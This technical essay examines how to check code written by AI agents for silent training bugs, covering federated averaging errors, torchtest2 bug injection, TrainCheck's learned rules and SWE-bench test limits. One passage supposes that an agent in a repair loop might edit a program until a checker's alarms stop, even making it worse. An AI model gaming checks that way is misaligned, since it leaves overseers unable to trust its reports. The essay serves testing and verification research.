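| 1 | 1.50 | 2.63 | 1.00 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.78 | 1.50 | 2.63 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 1.57 | 1.75 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 2.81 | 1.52 | 1.88 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 2.91 | 1.50 | 1.94 | 2.06 |

Both programs pass all three heuristics, because their losses change, both clients take part in every round, and nothing diverges. A final loss of 2.06 is suspicious only to someone who knows that 1.50 was possible. A longer run wouldn't reveal the fault, because the faulty program settles at a weight of 2 and a loss of 2.00, and its loss curve flattens out as a correct program's does.

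The bug can even lower the logged loss. An agent that leaves out the record counts when it averages weights may well leave them out when it averages the clients' losses. The reported loss is then 2 + ½(w − 2)², which after five rounds is 2.00 for the faulty program and 2.41 for one that averages the weights correctly.

A hand calculation exposes the fault after one round, since the weight should be 1.5 and is 1.0. A tester can find it without training anything, by giving the aggregation function two made-up updates with counts of 100 and 300 and comparing the output with the answer worked out on paper. This test takes a fraction of a second, but it requires a specification. For their experiments, Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues specify an objective in which each client's loss is weighted in proportion to its number of records.

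The test also needs clients with different numbers of records, because if both had 200, the two programs would give the same answer. Testing the aggregation function alone would miss a bug in what the clients report. Suppose each client sends the number of batches it processed instead of the number of records. With 32 records to a batch, A reports 4 and B reports 10. The aggregation is correct for those counts, but the model moves toward 2.86 instead of 3. The loss after five rounds is 1.53 instead of 1.50, a difference nobody would notice in a log. Checking a complete round, including the clients, against a hand calculation would still catch the bug, because the first result would be 1.43.

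These averaging bugs are easy to introduce because libraries have different defaults. The averaging function in Vector Institute's *Source code for fl4health.strategies.aggregate_utils* weights clients by record count by default. In fluke, another federated learning library, the programmer has to turn weighting on in the basic server. An agent that knows one library and writes for the other could get the wrong average without making any visible mistake. In NVIDIA FLARE, a client's weight is normally its number of training steps, but it defaults to 1.0 if the client doesn't report that number. If no client reports it, the average is unweighted and no error appears. Flower's newer FedAvg code is safer here because it checks the replies for the expected records before averaging.

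### Scoring the shared model on one client's data

The same example shows that Helmsman's server score can mislead, because it comes only from the first client's data. If A is the first client, the reported loss is ½w². Over five rounds, it rises from 0 to 4.22 with the correct program but only to 1.88 with the averaging bug, so the correct program seems to diverge and the faulty one looks better. If B is the first client, the reported loss falls in both runs and the correct program scores better. The example is extreme because the model starts at A's best weight, but in general the first client's score need not follow the average over all clients.

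FedReason's experiments show how unrepresentative a first client can be. In one of their most uneven divisions of CIFAR-10, client 0 held 4,955 images, of which 4,944 were birds. A model that answered "bird" to every picture would score 99.8% on images like these and 10% on a balanced test set. That division used a concentration parameter of 0.1, and lower values mean more uneven data. Helmsman's template for uneven data uses 0.5, so its first client would normally hold a wider mix, though still not the same mix as all fifteen clients together.

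Testing on the first client's data also makes certain bugs harder to see. The program in which every client loads the first client's data would train and test on the same narrow selection and probably get an excellent score.

This would be easy to fix. The program could set aside a balanced test set before dividing the data, as FedReason does with its 500 images, or test the model on every client and weight the scores by the number of test records. Fixing this matters more than adding another log heuristic, because the evaluator uses these scores to judge whether training works.

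### FedReason: an error that its own handler hid

FedReason is also a useful test of code that a language model writes and a server accepts automatically. A run lasts 60 rounds, and every ten rounds the server calls the model, Claude Opus 5.5. The model examines the clients' weights by running code on the server, can test a few candidates on the 500 test images, and then submits a short program for combining the clients' updates. The server tries the program on the current round and, if it works, uses it in every round until the next call. Whenever a program raises an exception or its output fails the checks on shape, size and finite values, the server falls back to FedAvg for that round and reports the error to the model at the next call.

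The server called the model 150 times in 24 runs. Each time, the first program submitted passed these checks, and the server never had to fall back to FedAvg.

Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues then audited the 120 programs from the 20 main runs and found one programming error. The program submitted at round 11 of a CIFAR-100 run tried to multiply arrays of incompatible shapes while weighting the clients in the model's last layer. This would normally have caused a crash, but the program's own exception handler caught the error and used a plain average weighted by record counts for that layer. The server therefore received a valid model and recorded no failure.

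The error message did appear in the program's printed diagnostics, which the server included in its next briefing. At round 21 the model identified "a broadcasting bug" in its program and submitted a corrected version. For ten rounds, training had used a different rule from the one the model had chosen. This couldn't be seen from the final accuracy, because the run still beat FedAvg.

All three of Helmsman's heuristics would have passed these rounds. Its search for error text might have caught the message, depending on the wording. Another program printed in the paper logs such events as "fallback FedAvg:" followed by the exception's text. In Python, that text normally omits the error's type, so the line may not contain the word "error" or "exception". All 120 programs had a handler that fell back to FedAvg, which keeps training going but turns a crash into a silent bug. A safer handler would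 report each fallback to the server, which could then count it as a failure.

One known error in 120 programs is a good record, but there may be others that nobody found. The programs were also short functions with ready-made helpers for most of the difficult steps. We should therefore not expect the same rate from agents that write whole training systems.

The more serious failure was a wrong inference in code that ran as written. In one CIFAR-10 run, three clients trained the full-width model, three trained a half-width version and four trained a quarter-width version, as weaker devices might. The language model inferred that two half-width clients were attackers who had deliberately mislabelled their trucks, because their updates strongly lowered the shared model's tendency to answer "truck". Its programs excluded them in 36 of the last 40 rounds. The experiment had no attackers. Neither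 client had any pictures of trucks, and honest training on such data lowers that tendency in the same way.

Excluding the two clients improved the score for trucks on the server's 500 images, so the evidence available to the language model seemed to confirm its diagnosis. But the server tested only the full-width model. The half-width model scored 58.5% at round 20 and 63.4% at round 40, when the two clients were included. It scored between 52.5% and 53.8% at rounds 30, 50 and 60, when they were excluded. A count of participating clients would not have revealed the problem either, because all ten still sent their results and the program gave two of them no weight. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues now recommend testing every width the system will serve. On the same 500 images, that would probably have exposed the drop by round 30.

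## torchtest2: how many injected bugs quick checks catch

Gwardys tested torchtest2, his own library of quick checks for PyTorch models, by adding known bugs to working programs. Helmsman's evaluator has not been tested this way. One call to torchtest2 runs 18 checks on a single batch of data, typically in about a second on a laptop, and each check returns a pass, a warning or a failure. Gwardys also tested four simpler methods, including a monitor that checks a short training run for symptoms much like those in Helmsman's prompt.

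### How the checks work

The gradient-flow check looks for weights that training can't update. It runs the batch through the model, computes the gradients and reports every trainable weight that has none. If a programmer defines a layer but forgets to use it, the layer gets no gradient because the output doesn't depend on it.

Computing gradients requires a single number to start from. If the user supplies no loss function, torchtest2 gets this number by multiplying each output by a fixed random number and adding the results. Adding the outputs directly would fail for the many classifiers that output probabilities, because these always add up to 1. The sum would never change, and the whole model would look disconnected.

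A weight can have a gradient and still never change if it was never passed to the optimizer. This happens when someone creates the optimizer and then replaces the model's last layer to suit a new task. The optimizer still holds the old layer's weights, so the new layer keeps its random starting values. The optimizer-coverage check compares the model's list of trainable weights with the optimizer's list and fails if any are missing.

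torchtest2 also checks batch independence. When a finished model classifies an X-ray, the answer shouldn't depend on which other X-rays are in the batch. torchtest2 runs the batch once, replaces the first example with a copy of the second, and runs it again. If the output for any other example changes, the model is mixing information between examples. Nobody needs to know the right outputs to run this test.

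Andrej Karpathy describes such mixing as a relatively common bug in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), and warns that the network will usually train anyway because it learns to ignore the other examples. In *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022), Ben Braiek and Khomh changed a small network for reading handwritten digits so that it normalised its probabilities across the wrong dimension, which mixed the images in a batch. The faulty network scored 99.45% on the test images, and the correct one scored 99.35%. A larger network with the same bug lost about three points on a harder dataset.

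The input-dependency check looks for inputs that the model ignores. It uses gradients to measure how the output responds to each input feature, and reports features that have no effect in any example. This doesn't work for whole-number inputs such as word codes, because gradients measure the effect of very small changes, and changing a code even by one gives a different word. For these inputs, torchtest2 gives each example the values of its neighbour in the batch and checks that the output changes.

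The last of these checks applies the old advice to train on one batch until the model has memorised it. A model that can't memorise a few examples is unlikely to learn 50,000. torchtest2 trains until the loss drops to 10% of its initial value, and fails the model if the loss doesn't fall or becomes infinite or NaN. It also inspects the gradients at every step. In one of Gwardys's test programs, a weight that controlled random noise became NaN after a few updates, but another operation hid the NaN from the output, so the loss stayed finite and training continued without the noise.

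An untrained classifier should spread its probability about evenly over its C categories, so its cross-entropy loss should be about ln C, or 2.30 for ten categories. A much higher starting loss suggests badly scaled weights or a mistake in the loss function.

### Injecting bugs into healthy models

Gwardys wrote code that can insert 17 kinds of silent bug into a healthy model, such as disconnecting a layer, mixing the examples in a batch or setting the learning rate to zero. He first tried the checks on 103 models from public libraries and his own collection.

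The first version of torchtest2 had passed its own test suite and a trial on random architectures, but it failed 21 of the 103 healthy models. These failures were mostly due to torchtest2 itself, and Gwardys fixed seven problems in it. The next version failed only four, but he had tuned it on these same models, so that result doesn't measure how often it would raise false alarms on other models.

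He therefore froze the tool and ran it on 191 models from families it had not been tested on before. He had selected these models before any run. The results cover 2,561 faulty versions of them, with 15 of the 17 kinds of bug.

A tool that failed every model would detect every bug, so Gwardys compared each faulty model with the same model without the bug. A detection counts only if the tool fails the faulty model and passes the bug-free one. He also tested 190 models containing a change that has no effect, and torchtest2 flagged none of them.

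The four simpler methods faced the same bugs:

- The smoke test runs one training step and requires a finite loss.
- Overfitting one batch requires the loss to fall by at least 10% within 100 steps.
- The older torchtest, a small library from 2019, checks that every trainable weight changes after one step and that the outputs are finite.
- The training monitor watches 100 steps for symptoms such as NaN values, exploding or vanishing gradients, weights that never change, and a loss that doesn't fall.

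| Method | Bugs detected, relative to the healthy twin | Faulty models with any alarm | Healthy models with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtest2 | 78% | 83% | 11 of 191 |
| Training monitor | 48% | 61% | 24 of 191 |
| Older torchtest | 40% | 64% | 45 of 191 |
| Overfitting one batch | 22% | 22% | 0 of 191 |
| Smoke test | 0% | 0% | 0 of 191 |

The smoke test, a runtime check, caught almost none of the injected bugs. It raised no false alarms on healthy models, but this isn't evidence of its accuracy, because Gwardys had dropped 18 candidate models that failed it.

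The older torchtest shows why the comparison with healthy twins matters. It raised an alarm on 64% of the faulty models but also on almost a quarter of the twins, so many of its alarms had nothing to do with the injected bug.

The other figures for torchtest2 count only failures. With warnings included, it flagged 90% of the bugs, but 23% of the healthy models also had at least one warning or failure.

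### Which bugs each method missed

The averages hide large differences between bugs. The next table gives detection rates on the unseen models, relative to the healthy twins. In the table, an attention mask marks which positions in a text are only padding, and dropout randomly switches off parts of the model during training.

| Injected bug | torchtest2 | Training monitor | Overfitting one batch |
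|---|---|---|---|
| A layer is never used | 94% | 87% | 0% |
| The optimizer lacks the last layer | 94% | 87% | 2% |
| The learning rate is zero | 94% | 87% | 96% |
| The gradients are NaN | 94% | 87% | 100% |
| The model ignores half of the input | 98% | 9% | 0% |
| The model mixes examples in a batch | 61% | 2% | 0% |
| The model ignores the attention mask | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| A layer declared frozen still trains | 94% | 0% | 0% |
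| Dropout stays on after training | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The monitor raised an alarm on every faulty model in the first four rows, where the bugs keep some or all of the weights from learning. It scores 87% on these rows, not 100%, because it also fails 13% of the healthy twins. The other five bugs let training proceed normally, and the monitor missed nearly all of them. Its overall score of 48% therefore depends heavily on how many bugs of each kind Gwardys put on his list.

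torchtest2 has the same problem in a milder form, since Gwardys wrote both the checks and the bugs, and for every bug he names the checks designed to catch it. The dropout result is partly a matter of policy. torchtest2 only warns about randomness after training, because some models use it on purpose, and those warnings covered 70% of the cases.

Overfitting one batch did worst among the methods that train the model for more than one step. A model with a missing layer can still memorise a few examples. The test is good at finding a model that can't learn at all, but an agent that relies on it will miss most of the other bugs in the table.

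### A bug that no loss curve shows

The batch-independence check also found a bug that nobody had injected, in the GCViT model from timm, a widely used library of image models. GCViT cuts each image into windows and processes each window using a "global query", a set of numbers it computes from the whole image.

Suppose a batch contains two images, A and B, with two windows each. The windows are in the order A, A, B, B, so the queries should be too. But the code used a function that repeats the whole list, which gives A, B, A, B. The second window of A got B's query, and the first window of B got A's. Switching to another PyTorch function, which repeats each query before moving to the next, fixes the bug.

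Gwardys ran each image alone and then in a batch of four. The model's raw scores, which averaged 0.21 in size, changed by up to 0.01. In a similar model without the bug, they changed by no more than a ten-millionth. So a GCViT prediction depends on which other images are in the batch, and measured accuracy can depend on the batch size. The loss and accuracy curves look normal. Testing the model on one image at a time wouldn't reveal the bug either, because both functions give the same result for a single image.

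Over three runs with different random seeds, torchtest2 flagged 14 of the 191 unseen models, all presumed healthy, and Gwardys examined each case by hand. Eight of the findings were true, five were false alarms, and one came from the way he had shrunk the model for the experiment. Several of the true findings were not bugs, because they concerned weights that the model needs only for other kinds of input. But three language models ignored their attention mask, so padding could change their predictions.

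One false alarm shows how hard it is to choose a tolerance. In an image model called LowFormer, an example's output changed slightly depending on which other examples were processed with it, but only because the graphics processor was rounding numbers coarsely. Gwardys eliminated the false alarm by repeating such comparisons at higher precision, but three injected mixing bugs, whose effects were about as small as the rounding errors, then no longer counted as failures.

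### Earlier tools and their better scores

Gwardys modelled the training monitor on two earlier tools. One of them, from *DeepDiagnosis* (Wardat, Dantas Cruz and colleagues, 2021), checks for eight symptoms, each with a fixed threshold. For example, it raises an alarm if the loss is no lower than its average over the previous five steps, or if more than 70% of a layer's neurons are inactive.

The other tool is AUTOTRAINER, which looks for five symptoms and then tries to repair the training setup. In *AUTOTRAINER*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues report that, across 495 models, the tool found all 316 problems in the 262 faulty ones and raised no alarm on the other 233.

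This is far better than the monitor's 48%, but the two experiments measured different things. Zhang and colleagues counted training problems of the five kinds that their tool looks for, so a bug that mixes examples without disturbing the loss wouldn't have counted as a problem. They also repeated the training runs until each problem had appeared. That is reasonable for testing whether the tool recognises a symptom, but a user normally trains once. In one of their examples, a 34-layer network developed too many inactive neurons in 80 of 100 runs, so a single run would have missed the problem one time in five. (Gwardys also had to rewrite the monitor for PyTorch and choose his own thresholds, so its score isn't a verdict on either original.)

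TheDeepChecker, by Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022), is the closest forerunner of torchtest2. It grew out of their *TFCheck* (2019), a set of rules. For example, each update should change a layer's weights by roughly 1% of their size, not by 50% or 0.001%. TheDeepChecker checks the data, starting weights and initial loss before training, monitors the model while it fits one batch, and then examines a longer training run.

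In Ben Braiek and Khomh's tests, TheDeepChecker identified the injected coding bug in 23 of 26 programs, or 88%. In the other three, it noticed only general training difficulties. Their reported recall of 96.4% is based on individual alarms rather than bugs, and one bug can set off several alarms.

It did less well on real bugs, catching seven out of ten from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and eight out of ten from the code-sharing site GitHub. Amazon's SageMaker Debugger, which applies rules to data saved during training, caught six out of ten in each group. All 20 bugs were of a type that mainly makes a model perform poorly, which suits tools that look for poor training. Ben Braiek and Khomh couldn't measure false alarms on these programs, because the programs might have needed more than the known fix.

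### Most real bugs are outside the model

Gwardys's results on real bugs are much less encouraging. He took 28 PyTorch bugs from a published collection of reproduced Stack Overflow questions. Thirteen crash the program, so they are noticeable without a special tool, and six were questions rather than bugs. Of the nine remaining silent bugs, only three could be caught by a tool that tests a model on one batch. torchtest2 flagged all three, one of them only with a warning. The other six were in the code around the model. For example, one program shuffled the images and their labels separately, and another computed the accuracy wrongly.

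His second source was 18 silent errors published with TrainCheck, a system that learns rules from healthy training runs. Again, torchtest2 could potentially catch only three. Gwardys reproduced two of these, and torchtest2 warned about both. The other 15 included data lost in transfers between graphics processors, bugs in training across many machines, and a training loop that forgot to clear the old gradients before computing new ones.

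The figure of three in 28 understates torchtest2's performance because it includes the crashes and the questions. Counting only silent bugs, torchtest2 could have caught three of nine and three of 18, or six of 27 in total (22%), which is still far below 78%. Gwardys also wrote 20 small programs with bugs that he considered typical, and torchtest2 flagged all 20, but he acknowledges that a tool's author tends to think of bugs the tool can detect.

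He also cautions that the proportions of the injected bugs don't match those of real ones, that he ran everything on one machine, and that most of the models were small and had random weights. The random weights may not matter much, because on 29 models with published, fully trained weights, torchtest2 flagged 86% of the injected bugs, compared with 79% for the same models with random weights.

Collections of real bugs also have problems. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024) examined 305 bugs from five collections, checking whether the code, the fix and the training data matched the original report and whether the data were realistic. Only 47 bugs (15.4%) met all these conditions. After relaxing the data conditions for one type of bug, they tried to reproduce 90 bugs and succeeded with 49. So neither injected nor collected bugs reliably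 show what goes wrong in practice. The six silent bugs within reach are also too few for a precise estimate.

Federated systems have a lot of code outside the model. torchtest2 could check the model that each client trains, but it would never run the server's aggregation code. The program with the averaging bug and the one in which every client loads the first client's data would therefore both pass all 18 checks.

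### What a pass is worth

The chance that a program is still faulty after passing the checks depends on the detection rate, how likely a bug was beforehand, and what share of healthy programs pass. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the programs an agent writes contain a silent bug. The true share depends on the agent and the task.

Out of 1,000 such programs, 300 are faulty and 700 are healthy. torchtest2 flags 83% of the faulty programs, so 51 of them pass. It also passes 94% of the healthy ones, or about 660. Of the roughly 710 programs that pass, 51 are faulty, which is 7%.

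This is Bayes' rule. If b is the chance of a bug before the check, d the share of faulty programs that trigger an alarm, and f the share of healthy programs that do, then

chance of a bug after a pass = b(1 − d) / (b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f))

The value of d should be the share of faulty models that trigger any alarm, not the rate relative to a healthy twin. Someone checking a new program has no healthy twin to compare it with, and will investigate an alarm whatever caused it. The table applies the formula to the rates on the unseen models. Its last column gives the chance of a bug after an alarm, bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

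| Method | Chance of a bug after a pass | Chance of a bug after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 30% | – |
| Smoke test | 30% | – |
| Overfitting one batch | 25% | near 100% |
| Older torchtest | 17% | 54% |
| Training monitor | 16% | 68% |
| torchtest2 | 7% | 86% |

Passing the smoke test doesn't change the chance that the code has a silent bug, while passing the training monitor roughly halves it. Of these methods, the monitor is the most similar to Helmsman's log heuristics, but it can also inspect the gradients and weights at every step. A pass from Helmsman's evaluator is therefore probably weaker evidence than a pass from the monitor, at least for bugs inside the model.

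All these figures assume that the agent's bugs resemble the injected ones. If they resemble the TrainCheck errors instead, torchtest2 can catch at most three in 18. At that rate, 250 of the 300 faulty programs pass along with the 660 healthy ones, and a program that passes has a 27% chance of containing a bug. At the Stack Overflow rate of three in nine, the chance is 23%.

Even the 27% is slightly generous, because it counts all three reachable errors as failures, but the two that Gwardys reproduced drew only warnings. A cautious user could treat warnings as alarms too, but would then have to investigate almost a quarter of the healthy programs. A program that passed would still have a 26% chance of containing a bug, if bugs outside the model draw warnings or failures as often as healthy models do.

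## TrainCheck: rules learned from healthy training runs

In 2022, part of BLOOM-176B, an open language model with 176 billion weights, drifted out of sync for ten days before anyone noticed, while the loss looked normal. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* describes the run, which took about three and a half months on 384 graphics processors (GPUs) in a French public supercomputer. A model this large doesn't fit on one GPU, so the engineers used tensor parallelism, which splits a layer's weights among several GPUs.

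They didn't split the LayerNorm layers, which rescale the numbers that pass between larger layers. These layers hold less than 1% of the weights, so each GPU in a group keeps its own copy, and all the copies must receive the same update.

In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trace the fault to gradient clipping in BF16Optimizer, a new component of Microsoft's DeepSpeed library. Clipping limits the size of an update. If the overall gradient is too large, the optimizer shrinks every part of it by the same factor. The optimizer should count each copied weight only once when it measures the gradient's overall size, but it has to include every copy when it shrinks the gradient. BF16Optimizer left out the extra copies when shrinking, so only the first GPU in each group shrank its LayerNorm gradients.

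Suppose a LayerNorm weight is 1.00 on two GPUs, its gradient is 0.8, and clipping should reduce the gradient to 0.2, but only the first GPU applies the clipping. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the simple update rule from the first section, the first GPU moves the weight to 0.98 and the second moves it to 0.92. This breaks an invariant, which is a condition that must hold at every step. Here, the invariant is that a weight copied across GPUs, rather than split between them, has the same value on all of them.

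The loss couldn't show this because the program computes it with the mismatched copies in place, and training adjusts the rest of the model to them. The damage appears when someone merges the pieces into a single file, which holds only one copy of each weight. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model, merging raised its test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 training steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

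The BLOOM engineers found the fault while investigating another error. The repair took between four and twelve days (Jiang and colleagues give different figures in different places). Michigan Engineering's *Improving AI models* claims that the bug made the final models unusable, but according to the paper, the engineers caught it before anyone used the model.

### How TrainCheck learns a rule

Comparing the copies after every step would have exposed the fault at once, but someone would have had to think of that check. TrainCheck, which Jiang and colleagues built at the University of Michigan, learns rules for checks like this from training programs people already trust, such as official tutorials.

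TrainCheck starts by recording these programs as they run. It replaces library functions with wrappers that log each call before running the original, and it logs changes to the model and the optimizer. Each record includes context such as the step number and the GPU. Saving all the weights would be far too slow, so it saves a hash of each group of weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any value does. Even so, one step of a small two-GPU run produces about 92,000 records.

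TrainCheck then proposes rules from five templates: two values must agree, one event must happen during another, certain calls must follow a set order, an argument must be the same (or different) in every call, and a function's output must meet some condition. For example, if two weights ever have the same value, TrainCheck proposes the rule that weights always agree.

In the recorded runs, 38 pairs of weights broke that proposed rule for each pair that satisfied it. A tool that kept only frequent patterns would have discarded the rule, but TrainCheck searches for a condition that separates the pairs that satisfy it from those that break it.

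In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a LayerNorm weight has the same hash, 411977, on both GPUs. A record from another layer, which is split between the GPUs, has a different hash, 650462. The two matching records are labeled as not split and the third as split, so TrainCheck makes the label part of the rule's condition. It drops the fact that the records are in GPU memory, because that is true of all three. The finished rule covers only unsplit weights with the same name, at the same step, on different GPUs of a group.

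If no condition separates the two sets, TrainCheck discards the proposal. It rejected one accidental pattern in which two unrelated settings matched in 99% of cases.

When a new program runs, TrainCheck records only the data it needs to test the selected rules, and checks each one wherever its condition applies. The table shows four of the rules in plain language.

| Rule | A real fault that breaks it |
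|---|---|
| Copies of an unsplit weight are identical on every GPU | BLOOM's clipping bug |
| A call to the optimizer's update function changes the model's weights | The optimizer holds an outdated set of weights |
| The program clears the old gradients before it computes new ones | A training loop from Stack Overflow that never clears them |
| An input processor returns as many items as it receives | The processor for Pixtral, an image-and-text model, kept only the first item |

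None of these rules needs a tolerance. Two correct runs may have different losses, but within each run the copies of a weight must match. A difference of one hundred-millionth in a single value raises an alarm. Jiang and colleagues had expected to need rules about probabilities, but concluded that most of the randomness comes from checking at too high a level.

Rules learned from one program can also apply to another. TrainCheck learned the BLOOM rule from a two-GPU run with a different optimizer. In a small reproduction of the fault, clipping first took effect at the second step, and TrainCheck raised an alarm at the third. Only LayerNorm weights broke the rule, so the developers knew where to look.

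A simpler version of the same idea has worked in a large training run. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes hash checks that engineers added mainly to catch defective GPUs. The checks also exposed bugs in the training code, including bugs that caused copies of the model to diverge.

### Eighteen of 20 real errors

Before building TrainCheck, Jiang and colleagues studied 88 silent errors from bug reports, forums and industry accounts. User code caused 32% of them and frameworks another 32%. Most of the rest came from mathematical operations, hardware and compilers.

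The researchers then reproduced 20 errors, six from this study and 14 new ones. TrainCheck caught 18, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. Its report identified the exact cause in ten cases and came close to the cause in the other eight.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues tested three detectors that check loss, accuracy and gradient size for sudden spikes, lack of progress or statistical outliers. An alarm counted only if the detector raised none on the repaired program. Together the three caught two errors, both in models that had stopped learning completely. The detectors, which closely resemble Helmsman's log heuristics, missed the other 18 errors even with exact numbers as input. A fourth method, which checks the shapes of inputs and outputs, caught one error.

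The 18 out of 20 figure is slightly inflated because six of the test errors were among the 88 that Jiang and colleagues studied before designing the templates. TrainCheck caught all six, as expected, and 12 of the 14 new ones (86%). They also chose suitable tutorials for it to learn from, and that choice matters a good deal, as described below.

Both misses were in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models. In one, the library miscalculated the total number of training steps and stopped training too early. Each step was correct, and the total is an ordinary Python number, which TrainCheck doesn't record because tracking all such numbers would slow the program too much. In the other, a function for saving the model left out some of its weights. Training was unaffected, and the incomplete copy existed only in a local variable, which TrainCheck doesn't check.

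Jiang and colleagues also report six previously unknown bugs, five in DeepSpeed and one in Hugging Face's Accelerate library. They found these bugs by applying learned rules to open bug reports with unknown causes. Users had already noticed that something was wrong, so these cases are better evidence of TrainCheck's value for diagnosis than for detection. Three of the bugs also weren't strictly silent, because one raised an error at start-up and two made training hang.

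### False alarms and running costs

To measure false alarms, Jiang and colleagues collected 63 tutorial programs without known bugs and sorted them into four classes, such as language modelling and image classification. The false alarm rate stayed below 2% when TrainCheck learned from five or six programs of the same class, and below 5% with two or three.

The paper doesn't define what these percentages are a share of. If they are shares of rules, a healthy program that faces 100 rules could raise two false alarms on average. A developer can dismiss two alarms in a few minutes, but an automated gate that allowed no alarms would reject many good programs.

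The number of rules also depends on human judgement. Six programs can produce about 3,000 rules, many of them redundant or about functions that hardly ever fail. Jiang and colleagues cut them to 100, favouring those for functions that are less tested or more likely to change.

Checking adds fairly little running time. In tests by Jiang and colleagues with 100 rules active, five of nine training programs slowed by 2% or less, and two others slowed by 11% and 17%. The remaining two, both toy programs, slowed by 40% and 63% because their steps are so short that any logging takes up a large share of the time. Learning the rules took up to 38 hours, but this happens before the new program runs.

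### When an agent writes something new

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested learned training rules on code written by language models. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, 2026) presents TrainCheck as a way to monitor large training runs, which is different from approving a new program. We therefore have to infer from the existing results how well TrainCheck would work on agents' code.

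Agents use the same libraries as people and can just as easily forget to clear the gradients or create the optimizer too early. TrainCheck has rules for both mistakes. User code caused only about a fifth of the 20 test errors, but TrainCheck caught all of those and missed two of the rest.

The supply of healthy examples is a bigger problem. As Gwardys notes, TrainCheck needs a known-good run, and none exists while someone is still writing a new architecture. Jiang and colleagues measured how much the examples matter, using the 18 errors that TrainCheck had caught:

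| Source of the rules | Share of the 18 errors caught |
|---|---|
| Two healthy runs of the same program with other settings | 91% |
| Two similar programs | 82% |
| Five tutorials chosen at random | 76% |

The first row doesn't apply to a newly written program, because it has no healthy history. The last row corresponds to detecting about 68% of all 20 errors. At that rate, 96 of the 300 faulty programs in the previous section's illustrative 1,000 would get through. If all 700 healthy programs also passed, 12% of the accepted programs would contain a bug. The figure was 27% for torchtest2, which could detect only three of 18 errors from the same collection. The 12% is optimistic because it assumes that there are no false alarms and that the agent's bugs resemble those in the collection.

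The errors missed by rules learned from randomly chosen tutorials often involved specialised features. One concerned mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of their parts. Only one of the 15 available DeepSpeed tutorials trained such a model, so a random selection would usually produce no relevant rule. When an agent writes a new algorithm, TrainCheck will often have few rules that apply, and it would raise no alarm for that reason alone. A useful report would therefore include how many rules TrainCheck tested, and on which parts of the program.

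The opposite problem occurs when a correct program breaks a rule because it differs from the examples. In one of the six new bugs, a user's model had stopped learning after the user spread it over several GPUs, because the software had replaced the model's weights while the optimizer still held the old ones. Jiang and colleagues checked the program against rules from a single tutorial for a very different kind of model and got 100 alarms, of which 52 pointed to the real fault. The other 48 were false, including 26 about a missing function, ReLU, that the user's model was never meant to call, and seven about settings specific to the tutorial, such as a dropout rate of 0.5.

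Jiang and colleagues dismissed the false alarms quickly because they fell into obvious groups. An agent in a repair loop like Helmsman's might instead change the code until the alarms stopped, for example by setting dropout to 0.5 and inserting ReLU functions, which would make the program worse.

Federated learning would cause its own false alarms. In ordinary training on several GPUs, all copies of the model must stay identical, but the weights of federated clients are supposed to differ until aggregation. A rule learned from ordinary training would wrongly flag these differences if the rule's condition for applying happened to match the federated run. TrainCheck would need to learn from healthy federated programs that together cover more than one aggregation method.

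Even with such examples, TrainCheck would probably miss the averaging bug. Hashes show whether two sets of weights are equal, but not whether one is the weighted average of others, and none of the five templates describes an average. The record counts are also ordinary Python numbers. TrainCheck might learn that healthy servers call a library's averaging function and raise an alarm when the agent's code doesn't, but it would also raise that alarm if the agent had written its own correct averaging code.

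TrainCheck has a better chance of catching the program in which every client loads the first client's data. The 18 errors it caught include a similar one, in which several data-loading processes shared a random seed and so fetched identical data. If the healthy examples loaded each client's data through the same library function, TrainCheck could learn that the client number must differ between calls.

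Rules learned from the agent's own program while it appears to work can miss its bugs. *SemLoc* (2026) tested a version of this approach on ordinary software, using Daikon, an older tool that infers relations between a program's variables. Daikon learned rules from the tests that each faulty program passed. In 451 of the 809 programs (56%), the failing tests broke none of those rules. The approach would do even worse on a bug that is present in every run, such as the wrong average, because the program's normal behaviour already includes the bug.

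Language models could also propose the rules, which would remove the restriction to five templates. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (2026) describes a tool called Oca that does this for ordinary programs and keeps the proposals that hold whenever the program runs. In a manually checked sample, 18% of Oca's rules were false in general, compared with 76% of Daikon's. A model that had read the user's plan could propose that the server must weight clients by their record counts. But if the program contains the averaging bug, its runs will violate this rule, and a tool that works like Oca will discard the rule instead of reporting the bug.

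## SWE-bench Verified: what passing a test suite shows

Unlike rules that a tool infers from a program's own behaviour, a test suite can expose a bug that is present in every run, provided that someone who knows what the program should do has written down the expected results. Much of the evidence on how well such suites work for checking agents' code comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software. Most of its tasks concern ordinary programs such as the web framework Django, though one of its projects is the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Developers of ordinary programs can usually say in advance what a function should return, so the code in SWE-bench is easier to test than training code.

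### How the benchmark reaches a verdict

SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task comes from an issue, such as a bug report, that a developer resolved with a pull request (a proposed change to the project's code). The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change, called a patch. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once a patch fixes the issue. The second set already passes on the old code and is run again to check that the patch hasn't broken other features. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both sets.

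SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks and filtered out those with unfair tests or vague descriptions. When OpenAI introduced it, it took passing the first set of tests to mean that "the edit solves the issue". Dijkstra's remark already implies that this isn't true in general, and the inference is even weaker here because developers wrote these tests to check one particular fix. A wrong patch that nobody anticipated may therefore pass, and a different patch that is equally good may fail.

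### Correct patches that fail

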